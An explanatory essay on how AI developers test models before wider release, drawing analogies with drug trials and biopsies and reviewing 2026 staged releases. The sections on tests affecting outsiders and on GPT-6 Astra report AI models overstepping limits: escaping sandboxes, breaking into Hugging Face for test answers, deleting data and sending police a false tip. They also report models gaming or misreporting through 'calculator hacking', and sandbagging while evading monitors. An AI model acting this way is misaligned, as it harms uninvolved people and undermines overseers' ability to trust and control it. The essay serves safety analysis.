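| 2 | 84,000 tasks | The first 18,000 tasks |
| 3 | 109,000 tasks | The first 44,000 tasks |

A test of fixed size with the same error limits needs about 63,000 tasks. Wald's test needs roughly 40,000 on average if the true rate is 1 in 100,000, and it can stop much sooner if the model is dangerous. If the true rate lies between the two rates being compared, at 1 in 30,000 for example, the test may run longer and reach either conclusion. Wald's test also counts all harmful events equally, so the developer needs a separate rule that stops the test at the first severe one.

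The developer must choose the stopping rule before it sees any results. If it plans a fixed test but checks the results daily and stops on the first day they look good, it will approve dangerous models more often than the stated 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on the probability of failures that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The limit applies to kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet, since a developer can often fix the known ones.

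Li and colleagues use a method that resembles a biologist's search for new species. The longer testers go without finding a new kind of failure, the less likely the next task is to produce one. In records of real coding work, they needed about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that this probability was below 10%, which is still high for a product with millions of users. They also acknowledge that no method based on sampling can limit the expected damage from failures that are extremely rare but enormously harmful.

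### Forecasting what a small test is unlikely to contain

A developer can rarely test as many requests before a release as the public will make afterwards. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to address this by measuring each request's chance of producing a harmful answer, instead of just recording whether one answer was harmful. A model that refuses a request once might comply if someone asked a thousand times.

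Jones and colleagues used requests that mostly sought instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. They found that the highest chance of a harmful answer to any single request grows in a regular way as the number of requests increases. Taking the logarithm of this chance twice gives nearly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of requests. With 1,000 requests, for example, the rise in risk from the top 1% to the top 0.1% helps to predict how risky the riskiest of 100,000 requests will be.

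Forecasts of the riskiest of 90,000 requests, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes tried, the figure was 72%. This is accurate enough to tell a remote risk from a likely one, but not for much finer decisions, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true risk of 0.1% or 10%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

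Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times as large as the test, while popular models receive billions of requests. They also assumed that the public's requests would resemble those in the test, although attackers adapt to each new model.

To save computing, most of their experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence. Angell and colleagues found a way to use less computing when measuring the chance of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect harmful answers from the altered version, and weight each one. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original does counts as one-thousandth of a harmful event.

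With this method, Angell and colleagues could estimate chances of a harmful answer of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. About 95% of the time, 500 answers taken directly from the original model would include no harmful ones. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on fairly small open-weight models. They also found that wording matters a great deal. One of 25 rewordings of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B from 0.02% to 45%.

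Outside testers often can't see a model's weights, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only its answers. The researchers look for prompts that produce moderately bad behaviour, then search near those for prompts that produce worse behaviour, and so on. If a tenth of prompts pass each of three steps, the chance of passing all three is one in 1,000. They can estimate the chance of severe behaviour with as few as 200 prompts. However, they studied only extremely long and repetitive answers, and their prompts come from an artificial mixture. They warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

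*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a model in conditions closer to real use. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI compares its predictions with what happened.

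Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the worst error was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high, probably mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce ChatGPT's working conditions closely enough. On average, the method did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It did better when rates changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

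With about 700,000 replies, Williams and colleagues expected to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies. At 100 million replies a day, a problem just below that threshold would still occur almost 3,000 times daily. Their limit is about seven times higher than the rule of three would give because they assume, more cautiously, that the audit is certain to reveal a new problem only if it appears at least ten times. They add that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

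### Harm that takes time to appear

None of these calculations helps if the harm appears after the test has ended. Drug researchers learned this on 13 March 2006, when they gave six healthy men in London TGN1412, an experimental antibody designed to stimulate the immune system. They dosed the men minutes apart and, according to *TGN1412*, had calculated the starting dose as a fraction of the dose that seemed harmless in animals.

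All six men became seriously ill as their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory chemicals. *Immunopathogenesis and treatment of cytokine storm in COVID-19* reports that one of these chemicals rose within an hour and that serious complications, including lung and kidney failure, followed within a few hours. All six survived after intensive treatment, but *Living in LALA land?* notes that some had permanent injuries.

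Dosing six volunteers revealed no more than dosing one would have, because the last received the drug before the first had time to react. If the researchers had dosed one man and waited until the next day, they would probably have spared the other five. European regulators issued guidelines after the trial. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* describes the 2017 revision, which covers "sentinel dosing", in which one person receives the drug before the rest of the group, and fixed waiting periods between one person or small group and the next. *Designing integrated early-phase protocols to reduce substantial modifications*, a German consensus paper, states that a sentinel is generally appropriate for every new group and that researchers should justify any exception.

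The wait has to be long enough for the harm to appear. *Translating stem cell research to the clinic* advises researchers to choose an interval that would reveal both immediate and somewhat delayed effects, based on animal results, earlier human trials and how long the treatment stays active. Even a good interval after a single dose can miss effects that build up. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* points out that a volunteer in a 2016 French trial of another drug died during the part in which people took repeated doses.

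AI releases vary in the same way. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers so quickly that waiting a few minutes after the first small group received it would probably have revealed the problem. GPT-4o's flattery was harder to catch because users' reactions to it could change over many conversations.

A larger test can make up for a short one only if some of the harm appears before the test ends. Suppose that 1,000 people use a model for 14 days and none comes to harm. If any harm would appear within hours, the upper limit on the share of users harmed is 0.3%. Now suppose that harm takes 60 days to appear on average, but the delay varies widely. Under a common statistical model of such delays, only about 21% of eventual cases would be visible by day 14, so the limit rises to about 1.4%. Testing nearly 5,000 people would bring it back to 0.3%. But if harm never appears before day 30, a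 14-day test can't set any limit on it, even with a million people.

Slow social harms may be of this last kind. People might become dependent on a chatbot over a year, and a school may need several terms to find out whether its pupils still learn to write. Misuse can also be missed because the person responsible tries to hide it. A company may discover a break-in months later and never learn that the attacker used a particular model. The developer would then record a clean trial even though the harm had already happened.

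One partial solution is to watch for early signs. Doctors, for example, can measure inflammatory chemicals before organs fail. A developer might track how many hours people spend with a chatbot, or look for accounts that probe other people's software for weaknesses. According to Kaur, doctors should use such signs only if they predict the outcome that matters. Heavy use of a chatbot might indicate dependence, but it might also just mean that someone has a long report to write.

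### How long rivals leave for testing

A developer that fears slow harm might want to test for years, but its rivals may release a similar model in the meantime. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected many other companies to have models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Its first partners received the model in early April, so the estimate implies that relatively few companies would have such a model for about 8 to 14 months in total. That is enough time for several rounds of security testing, but not for a two-year study of how a model affects schools.

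The estimate is a forecast by a company with a stake in the subject. The best open-weight models currently trail the strongest hosted ones by months rather than years. But an average gap doesn't show how long rivals will take to match a particular release, because a rival may catch up in general ability while remaining behind in the skill that worries the developer, or the reverse.

Waiting a few extra months could also help defenders fix software flaws, even if the developer learned nothing new about its model. In about two months, Anthropic's partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, which they could begin to fix before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws now takes longer than finding them.

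Rivals limit testing much as a growing tumour does. As the tumour grows, the surgeon's decision matters more, because the patient may need a larger operation or lose the chance of a cure. But rivals' progress tends to make one developer's decision less important, since withholding a model prevents less harm once others offer the same abilities.

Rivals may also work harder when they hear that a developer is holding back a powerful model, whereas postponing an operation doesn't make a tumour grow faster. The developer mostly has to guess what its rivals have not yet released, while a doctor can measure a visible tumour again a week later.

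## Keeping the test itself from doing lasting harm

A developer learns more from a larger or longer test, but the test also has more chances to do damage. The threshold method includes this damage in c, the cost of the probe. The damage from a skin biopsy is small enough to ignore, but a biopsy of some other organs can spread the disease the doctor is looking for. In 2026, several AI tests also harmed people who had nothing to do with them.

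### The risks of a skin biopsy

Lauria and colleagues (2010), in a European guideline on using skin samples to diagnose nerve damage, put the rate of side effects from a 3 mm punch at 1.9 per 1,000, based on about 35,000 biopsies. Most were minor, such as mild infections. The rate is probably higher in ordinary practice, because the data came from experienced centres that mostly sampled healthy-looking skin. Even several times that rate would be low, and doctors can usually treat the complications easily.

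A more serious worry is that cutting through a melanoma might spread it. *Does Transecting a Melanoma on Initial Biopsy Affect the Outcome?* (2012) describes two ways this could happen. The blade might move cancer cells into nearby tissue or into blood or lymph vessels, or the healing wound might encourage the remaining cells to grow. Early data suggested worse outcomes after partial biopsies, but doctors tend to use them on large or awkwardly placed melanomas, which may have worse outcomes anyway.

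*The rate of melanoma transection with various biopsy techniques* (2013) reviewed 479 melanomas treated at one institution. Doctors cut through the tumour in 1.5% of excisional biopsies, 4.1% of punch biopsies and 9.0% of saucerization biopsies, in which the doctor scoops the lesion out with a curved blade. Patients whose tumours were cut through survived for 1,012 days on average, compared with 1,074 days for matched patients, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.72).

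The researchers acknowledge that they had few such patients. Even if all 479 biopsies had been saucerizations, 9% would be only 43. If each group had 43 patients and a fifth of each group died, the 95% margin of error on the difference in death rates would be about 17 percentage points either way, so the study could easily miss an increase from 20% to 30%. The average survival times of under three years also suggest that the follow-up was too short to show many late recurrences.

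A Scottish registry provides better evidence. Researchers compared 270 patients who had a partial biopsy of an invasive melanoma with 496 who had an excisional one, matching them by age, sex, and the depth and location of the tumour. The type of biopsy had no significant effect on recurrence or on deaths from melanoma. With a fifth of each group dying, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

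Spreading the cancer is therefore probably a minor risk of a skin biopsy compared with a wrong diagnosis. The same 2012 review reports that partial sampling caused more than half of the missed melanomas in cases at one large American insurer of doctors.

### Cancers that a needle can spread

A doctor usually samples a liver tumour by passing a needle through the skin into the liver. Cancer cells can stay behind along the needle's track and grow into a new tumour, which doctors call seeding. Silva and colleagues (2008) pooled eight studies of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, and found seeding in 2.7% of patients after a biopsy, or about 0.9% a year.

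Doctors can often remove or treat the new tumour, but 2.7% is still a high risk for a test that might be unnecessary. In patients with cirrhosis (a scarred liver), this cancer often looks distinctive enough on a scan for doctors to diagnose it without a biopsy. They can then use biopsies only when the scan is unclear.

Doctors also rarely biopsy a suspected testicular cancer. They rely on ultrasound and blood tests, then remove the whole testicle through a cut in the groin, because cutting the scrotum could give the cancer a new route to spread. Capelouto and colleagues (1995) pooled earlier studies and found that the cancer returned locally in 2.9% of patients whose scrotum a doctor had cut or punctured, compared with 0.4% of the others. They found no significant difference in survival, so the benefit of the precaution may be modest. Avoiding biopsy also means that some men lose a testicle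 to a lump that turns out to be harmless.

The danger is greater in retinoblastoma, a cancer of the eye that mostly affects young children. Doctors can usually cure it while it remains inside the eye, but a needle through the wall of the eye could let cancer cells escape. So they diagnose it by looking through the pupil and using scans, and begin treatment without a tissue sample. Berry and colleagues (2017) showed that fluid from the front of the eye contains DNA from the tumour, so doctors may be able to learn about the tumour's genes without putting a needle into the tumour itself.

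Doctors usually can't skip the biopsy for a sarcoma, a cancer of bone or soft tissue, because its many types need different treatments and a scan often can't tell them apart. The surgeon therefore plans the needle's path through tissue that the later operation will remove, so that any cancer cells the needle leaves behind come out with the tumour.

A badly planned biopsy can do serious harm. Mankin, Mankin and Simon (1996) studied 597 patients with suspected sarcomas and similar tumours. In 19.3% of cases, problems with the biopsy forced doctors to change the treatment, often to a more complex operation. Eighteen patients had an unnecessary amputation. Errors and complications were two to twelve times as common when the referring hospital did the biopsy instead of the treating centre.

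Doctors therefore skip a risky biopsy if they can choose a treatment without it, and otherwise do it in a way that contains the risk. Even a tiny risk of spread is not worth taking for a result that couldn't change the treatment, so the rate of spread alone doesn't determine whether a biopsy is justified.

### When a limited release leaks

An AI model can also spread through the people who test it. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced its language model LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers, considering each application individually. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but could not recall the ones people had already downloaded.

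Nobody has linked a major disaster to the leak of LLaMA's weights, and many people used them for harmless experiments. The model was weak by today's standards. But Meta had limited the release partly to prevent misuse, and the leak removed that limit before Meta could have learned much from the researchers it had given access. With a more dangerous model, a similar leak could do all the harm that the limited release was meant to avoid.

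Outsiders also reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced its release to selected organisations. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Bloomberg reported two weeks later that a small group on a private Discord channel had been using the model regularly since the announcement. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appeared to have been involved.

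Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its own core systems or gone beyond the vendor's. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* reports that the group said it had used the model for "building simple websites". If that is true, the leak did little harm, but mostly because of who found the way in.

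LLaMA's leak was worse in one important respect, because people obtained the weights. The Discord group reportedly gained only access to a hosted model, which Anthropic could cut off once it knew about the group. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access two weeks after the launch.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, quotes the security executive David Lindner, who said that a leak "was bound to happen" and thought that thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. If each of 300 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 3%. With 3,000 people, it is about 26%. Adding organisations makes a trial more informative but also increases the chance of a leak.

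A test that might leak the model can be much better than releasing the model untested and still be worse than withholding it, so whether the test is worthwhile depends on what the developer would do without it. Suppose that leaking a harmful model loses 1,000, the same as releasing one in the earlier example. A leak adds to the expected loss only if the test would have flagged the model, because the developer would release a model that passed. At a 5% chance of harm, testing is better than immediate release unless the chance of a leak is above 64%. At a 20% chance of harm, the developer would otherwise withhold the model, and testing stops being worthwhile once the chance of a leak reaches about 17%.

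### Tests that affected other people's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into part of OpenAI's research systems. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

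To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had tested them without many of the safeguards its public products have. The most informative test of a dangerous ability can therefore be the most dangerous to run.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal data and several of the company's credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. It still had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and report the break-in to the police. When it asked hosted AI models to help analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model. OpenAI (2026) also found that its models had used four accounts on other online services.

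Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI, the company running the test, did. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. One OpenAI team had noticed some related behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a security problem in early July didn't recognise its importance.

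OpenAI withdrew the research model from use and paused some training. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that the pause lasted two weeks. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, was still on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company described the costs and delays as significant.

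Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which its models had gained access to real systems during security tests. In all four, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. In one, 15 real systems installed harmful software that the model had published. In another, the model downloaded a company's user data and deleted some of its records. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations affected by the first three incidents had noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

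The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem, although it had allowed internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute's security tests no longer include internet access by default.

A test can affect outsiders without involving hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases where its models exploited a software flaw, submitted forms they should not have, or worked around restrictions on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

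In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. However, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model sent it on 18 July and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September. The police learned of it in October and called the delay "unacceptable".

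A patient agrees to the risks of a biopsy and benefits from the result, but Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had not agreed to be involved in these incidents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Even so, a developer that bears only part of the harm from its tests has less reason to contain them than a surgeon has to plan a needle's path.

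### What containment requires

The most obvious precaution is to run dangerous tests on computers with no route to the outside world. Anthropic believes this would have prevented its four security incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep security tests offline by default and to check the isolation before every test. It also asks them to have the model look for ways out first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. OpenAI's case shows why these checks are needed, since its models escaped from an environment the company had already tested.

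Isolation makes a test less realistic, though. Anthropic recreated part of its most worrying incident in a simulation and found that two newer models took harmful actions less often than Claude Mythos 5 had. In one exercise, they took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models took that action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world. A sealed test can show that a model can attack a company, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model would attack one it knew was real.

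Some tests need the internet, for example to measure how well a model handles ordinary websites. During these tests, a developer can monitor the model and stop it as soon as it goes beyond the task. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most serious kind of alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This will interrupt some harmless work, but an interrupted test is usually easy to restart.

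Monitoring can fail too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents, but that separate monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and these monitors treated the harm as unreal. After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. It also moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others, which made testing safer but less informative.

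Developers can also make a test less likely to go wrong by giving the model a task it can complete. The test behind the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with each other without permission. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution and to state exactly what the model may and may not do. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. Checking thousands of tasks takes time, and developers may lose some of the hardest ones, which are useful for measuring the strongest models.

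Following the sarcoma surgeon's approach, a developer could plan the clean-up before the test begins. It could give the model temporary accounts that can be cancelled afterwards, record every outside system the model contacts, and decide in advance who will warn the owners of those systems. Without such a plan, the developer may have to work out later which systems the model reached. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed an incident from January. It later searched roughly 481 million and had a model review 9.2 million of them more closely. It found no other cases as serious, but by then the victim of the January incident had gone months without a warning.

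Sarcoma patients do better when the treatment centre takes the sample, but that doesn't mean developers should do all their own testing. Anthropic's four incidents happened in an outside partner's environment, while OpenAI's happened in its own. Outside testers are also valuable because they don't profit from a clean result. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight group Transluce argued that the October disclosures showed the need for independent checks. Holding developers and outside testers to the same containment standard would make more sense.

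That standard can delay testing. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside security tests of its unreleased models and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. A smaller developer or a university laboratory may be unable to afford similar precautions and might have to leave the most dangerous tests to others.

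Sometimes a developer should skip the test, as doctors do with a suspected retinoblastoma. If safer evidence already suggests that a model could carry out serious attacks, the developer can apply its strictest safeguards without making the model attack anything. OpenAI has partly done this with its Astra models, which it monitors more widely because they "may have cyber-critical capabilities". The developer may restrict a model less dangerous than it feared, much as a surgeon sometimes removes a harmless lump. Unlike the surgeon, it can lift the restrictions later if it finds a safe way to run the test.

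## Deciding when to widen access

A biopsy is useful only if it can change the plan. Likewise, a limited release adds little safety unless some result would lead the developer to delay, change or cancel the wider release. A developer can commit to this in advance by setting a gate, which is a condition that must hold before access widens. If the developer never says which results would count as failure, it can go ahead after almost any result.

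### Four releases from 2026

| Model | First users | Length of each stage | What the developer examined | Stated gate | Could the result have changed the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners from 7 April, about 150 more from 2 June | 8 weeks, then 1 week until the public release of Fable 5 on 9 June | Flaws in important software and, separately, safeguards for the public version | Safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably | Yes, but it depended on tests of the safeguards, not on the partners' work |
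| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 government-approved partners from 26 June | 13 days until general access on 9 July | Whether safeguards limited misuse without blocking normal work | No pass mark, only a plan to widen access within weeks | It could easily have changed the safeguards, less easily the schedule |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations from 3 September | 1 day until it began reaching ordinary subscribers, 5 days until general access through Amazon | Hacking ability, safeguards and behaviour, mostly before 3 September | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Internal tests had already delayed the release, but one day of use could reveal little |
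| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone, through Moonshot's apps and API, from 23 October | About 12 days until Moonshot published the weights | Hacking ability, before the hosted release | A date, 4 November, rather than a condition | Only if Moonshot had broken a public promise |

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners, it said it hoped to offer similar abilities to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. This condition delayed wider release for two months. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote in an update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer had strong enough safeguards yet. On 2 June it said it still had to develop them. A week later it released Fable 5 and declared the safeguards robust enough. They may have been nearly finished on 2 June, so the quick change doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic rushed. But Anthropic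 had set no numerical threshold for the safeguards, so outsiders could not check whether they met the condition.

The evidence was substantial but incomplete. Outsiders paid by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for weaknesses and found no universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. A doctor whose sample looked suspicious but was too small to judge would normally take another. Anthropic released the model, arguing that the aim is to make such jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone uses them widely. That aim may be sensible, but it is easier to meet than reliably preventing jailbreaks.

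The partners' work could not have settled when to widen access. They used Mythos Preview to find flaws in software, not to attack the safeguards that Anthropic was building for the public. Fable 5 was also a newer model than Mythos Preview. The 150 organisations that joined from 2 June had at most a week before the public release, so whatever they learned came too late to affect it.

Anthropic also made its conditions for release easier to meet by withholding some of Fable 5's abilities. When the model's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. A developer can therefore respond to a worrying result by releasing most of a model's abilities and withholding the rest, an option that surgeons seldom have.

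### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to test more directly whether the model's safeguards limited misuse and still let legitimate users do normal work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), the government had approved roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. These customers can easily find harmless requests that the safeguards block by mistake, but they are a poor substitute for attackers. To imitate attackers, OpenAI used hired experts and its own models, which ran for the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, searching for universal jailbreaks.

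OpenAI didn't say how many mistaken blocks or successful attacks would postpone the wider release. It already planned general access "in the coming weeks" on the first day of the preview, and Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) later gave the date as 9 July. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*, reported the next day that the models were available to everyone. Even finding no problems at 20 organisations would have been consistent with problems at one in seven organisations more widely.

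GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a test that changed the plan, though OpenAI ran the test before any outside release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its precautions for dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

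OpenAI had confirmed the rating by 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the model broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. The company delayed the release by some weeks, although a spokesperson attributed part of the delay to the pause after the Hugging Face break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

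OpenAI then judged Astra's safeguards good enough. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in without its usual safeguards. Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

One unfavourable result in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) was that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. Even so, a model's clean results are weaker evidence if it can hide deliberate underperformance. The overview doesn't give a level of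 monitorability below which OpenAI would have postponed the release.

The staged release was very short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in the Daybreak Access programme would get Astra first, on 3 September, and paying customers within days. ChatGPT Plus subscribers got it the next day, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. On 8 September, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced general access for Amazon's cloud customers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the model to businesses at first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities, and Notebookcheck reports that a spokesperson also gave limited computing capacity as a reason for the stages. A day is too short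 to deal with vulnerabilities, since the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average.

OpenAI is releasing Astra's advanced hacking abilities in a slower stage. Forlini reports that the first testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI will admit more testers once it is confident that the model has "the right calibration". If the results are bad, OpenAI can extend this stage without delaying the rest of the release. But "the right calibration" is as hard for outsiders to check as Anthropic's gate was.

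### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro was the only step in the table that nobody can reverse, and it had the firmest date. The Chinese company Moonshot offered the model through its apps and API on 23 October and promised on its Kimi website to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. Ordinary users could have exposed a serious fault in the meantime, but Moonshot had announced the date before it had their results, so delaying the release because of it would have meant breaking a promise.

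Moonshot's main precaution came earlier. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

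Moonshot did at least measure the effect of its precaution, and it reported that the released model scored below DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%. If that is right, attackers gained little that they couldn't already download. But the comparison comes from a single in-house test, and people can retrain published weights on the missing material.

Moonshot had also published K3's weights after an unfavourable outside test. TechInformed reports that government testers found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The published model therefore offered little protection even before anyone altered it.

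### Early access as preparation

A biopsy informs the doctor but doesn't prepare the patient's body for the operation. Early access to an AI model can both inform the developer and help others prepare for wider release. Anthropic started Project Glasswing so that the owners of important software could repair it before attackers had models as capable as Mythos Preview.

By 22 May the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of these flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

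Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Security firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them by 22 May, leaving 455 without a known patch. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported, so about 1,280 serious flaws were known to be open less than three weeks before Fable 5's release.

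Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that the industry usually allows before a flaw becomes public, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the volunteers were overloaded. Several of the volunteers had asked the company to slow down.

Later figures suggest that time alone did not solve the problem. Anthropic knew of 97 patches for open-source flaws of any severity on 22 May (Openwall, 2026). *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 in early September. The security company VulnCheck reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but recorded only 15 more fixes, bringing the total to 217.

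Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, so the 217 fixes are better compared with the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public by November than with all 37,966. About 3% of those public findings had a recorded fix, which is still very low. But Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public record covers only open-source software, so it would not include repairs that Microsoft or Cisco quietly made to their own programs.

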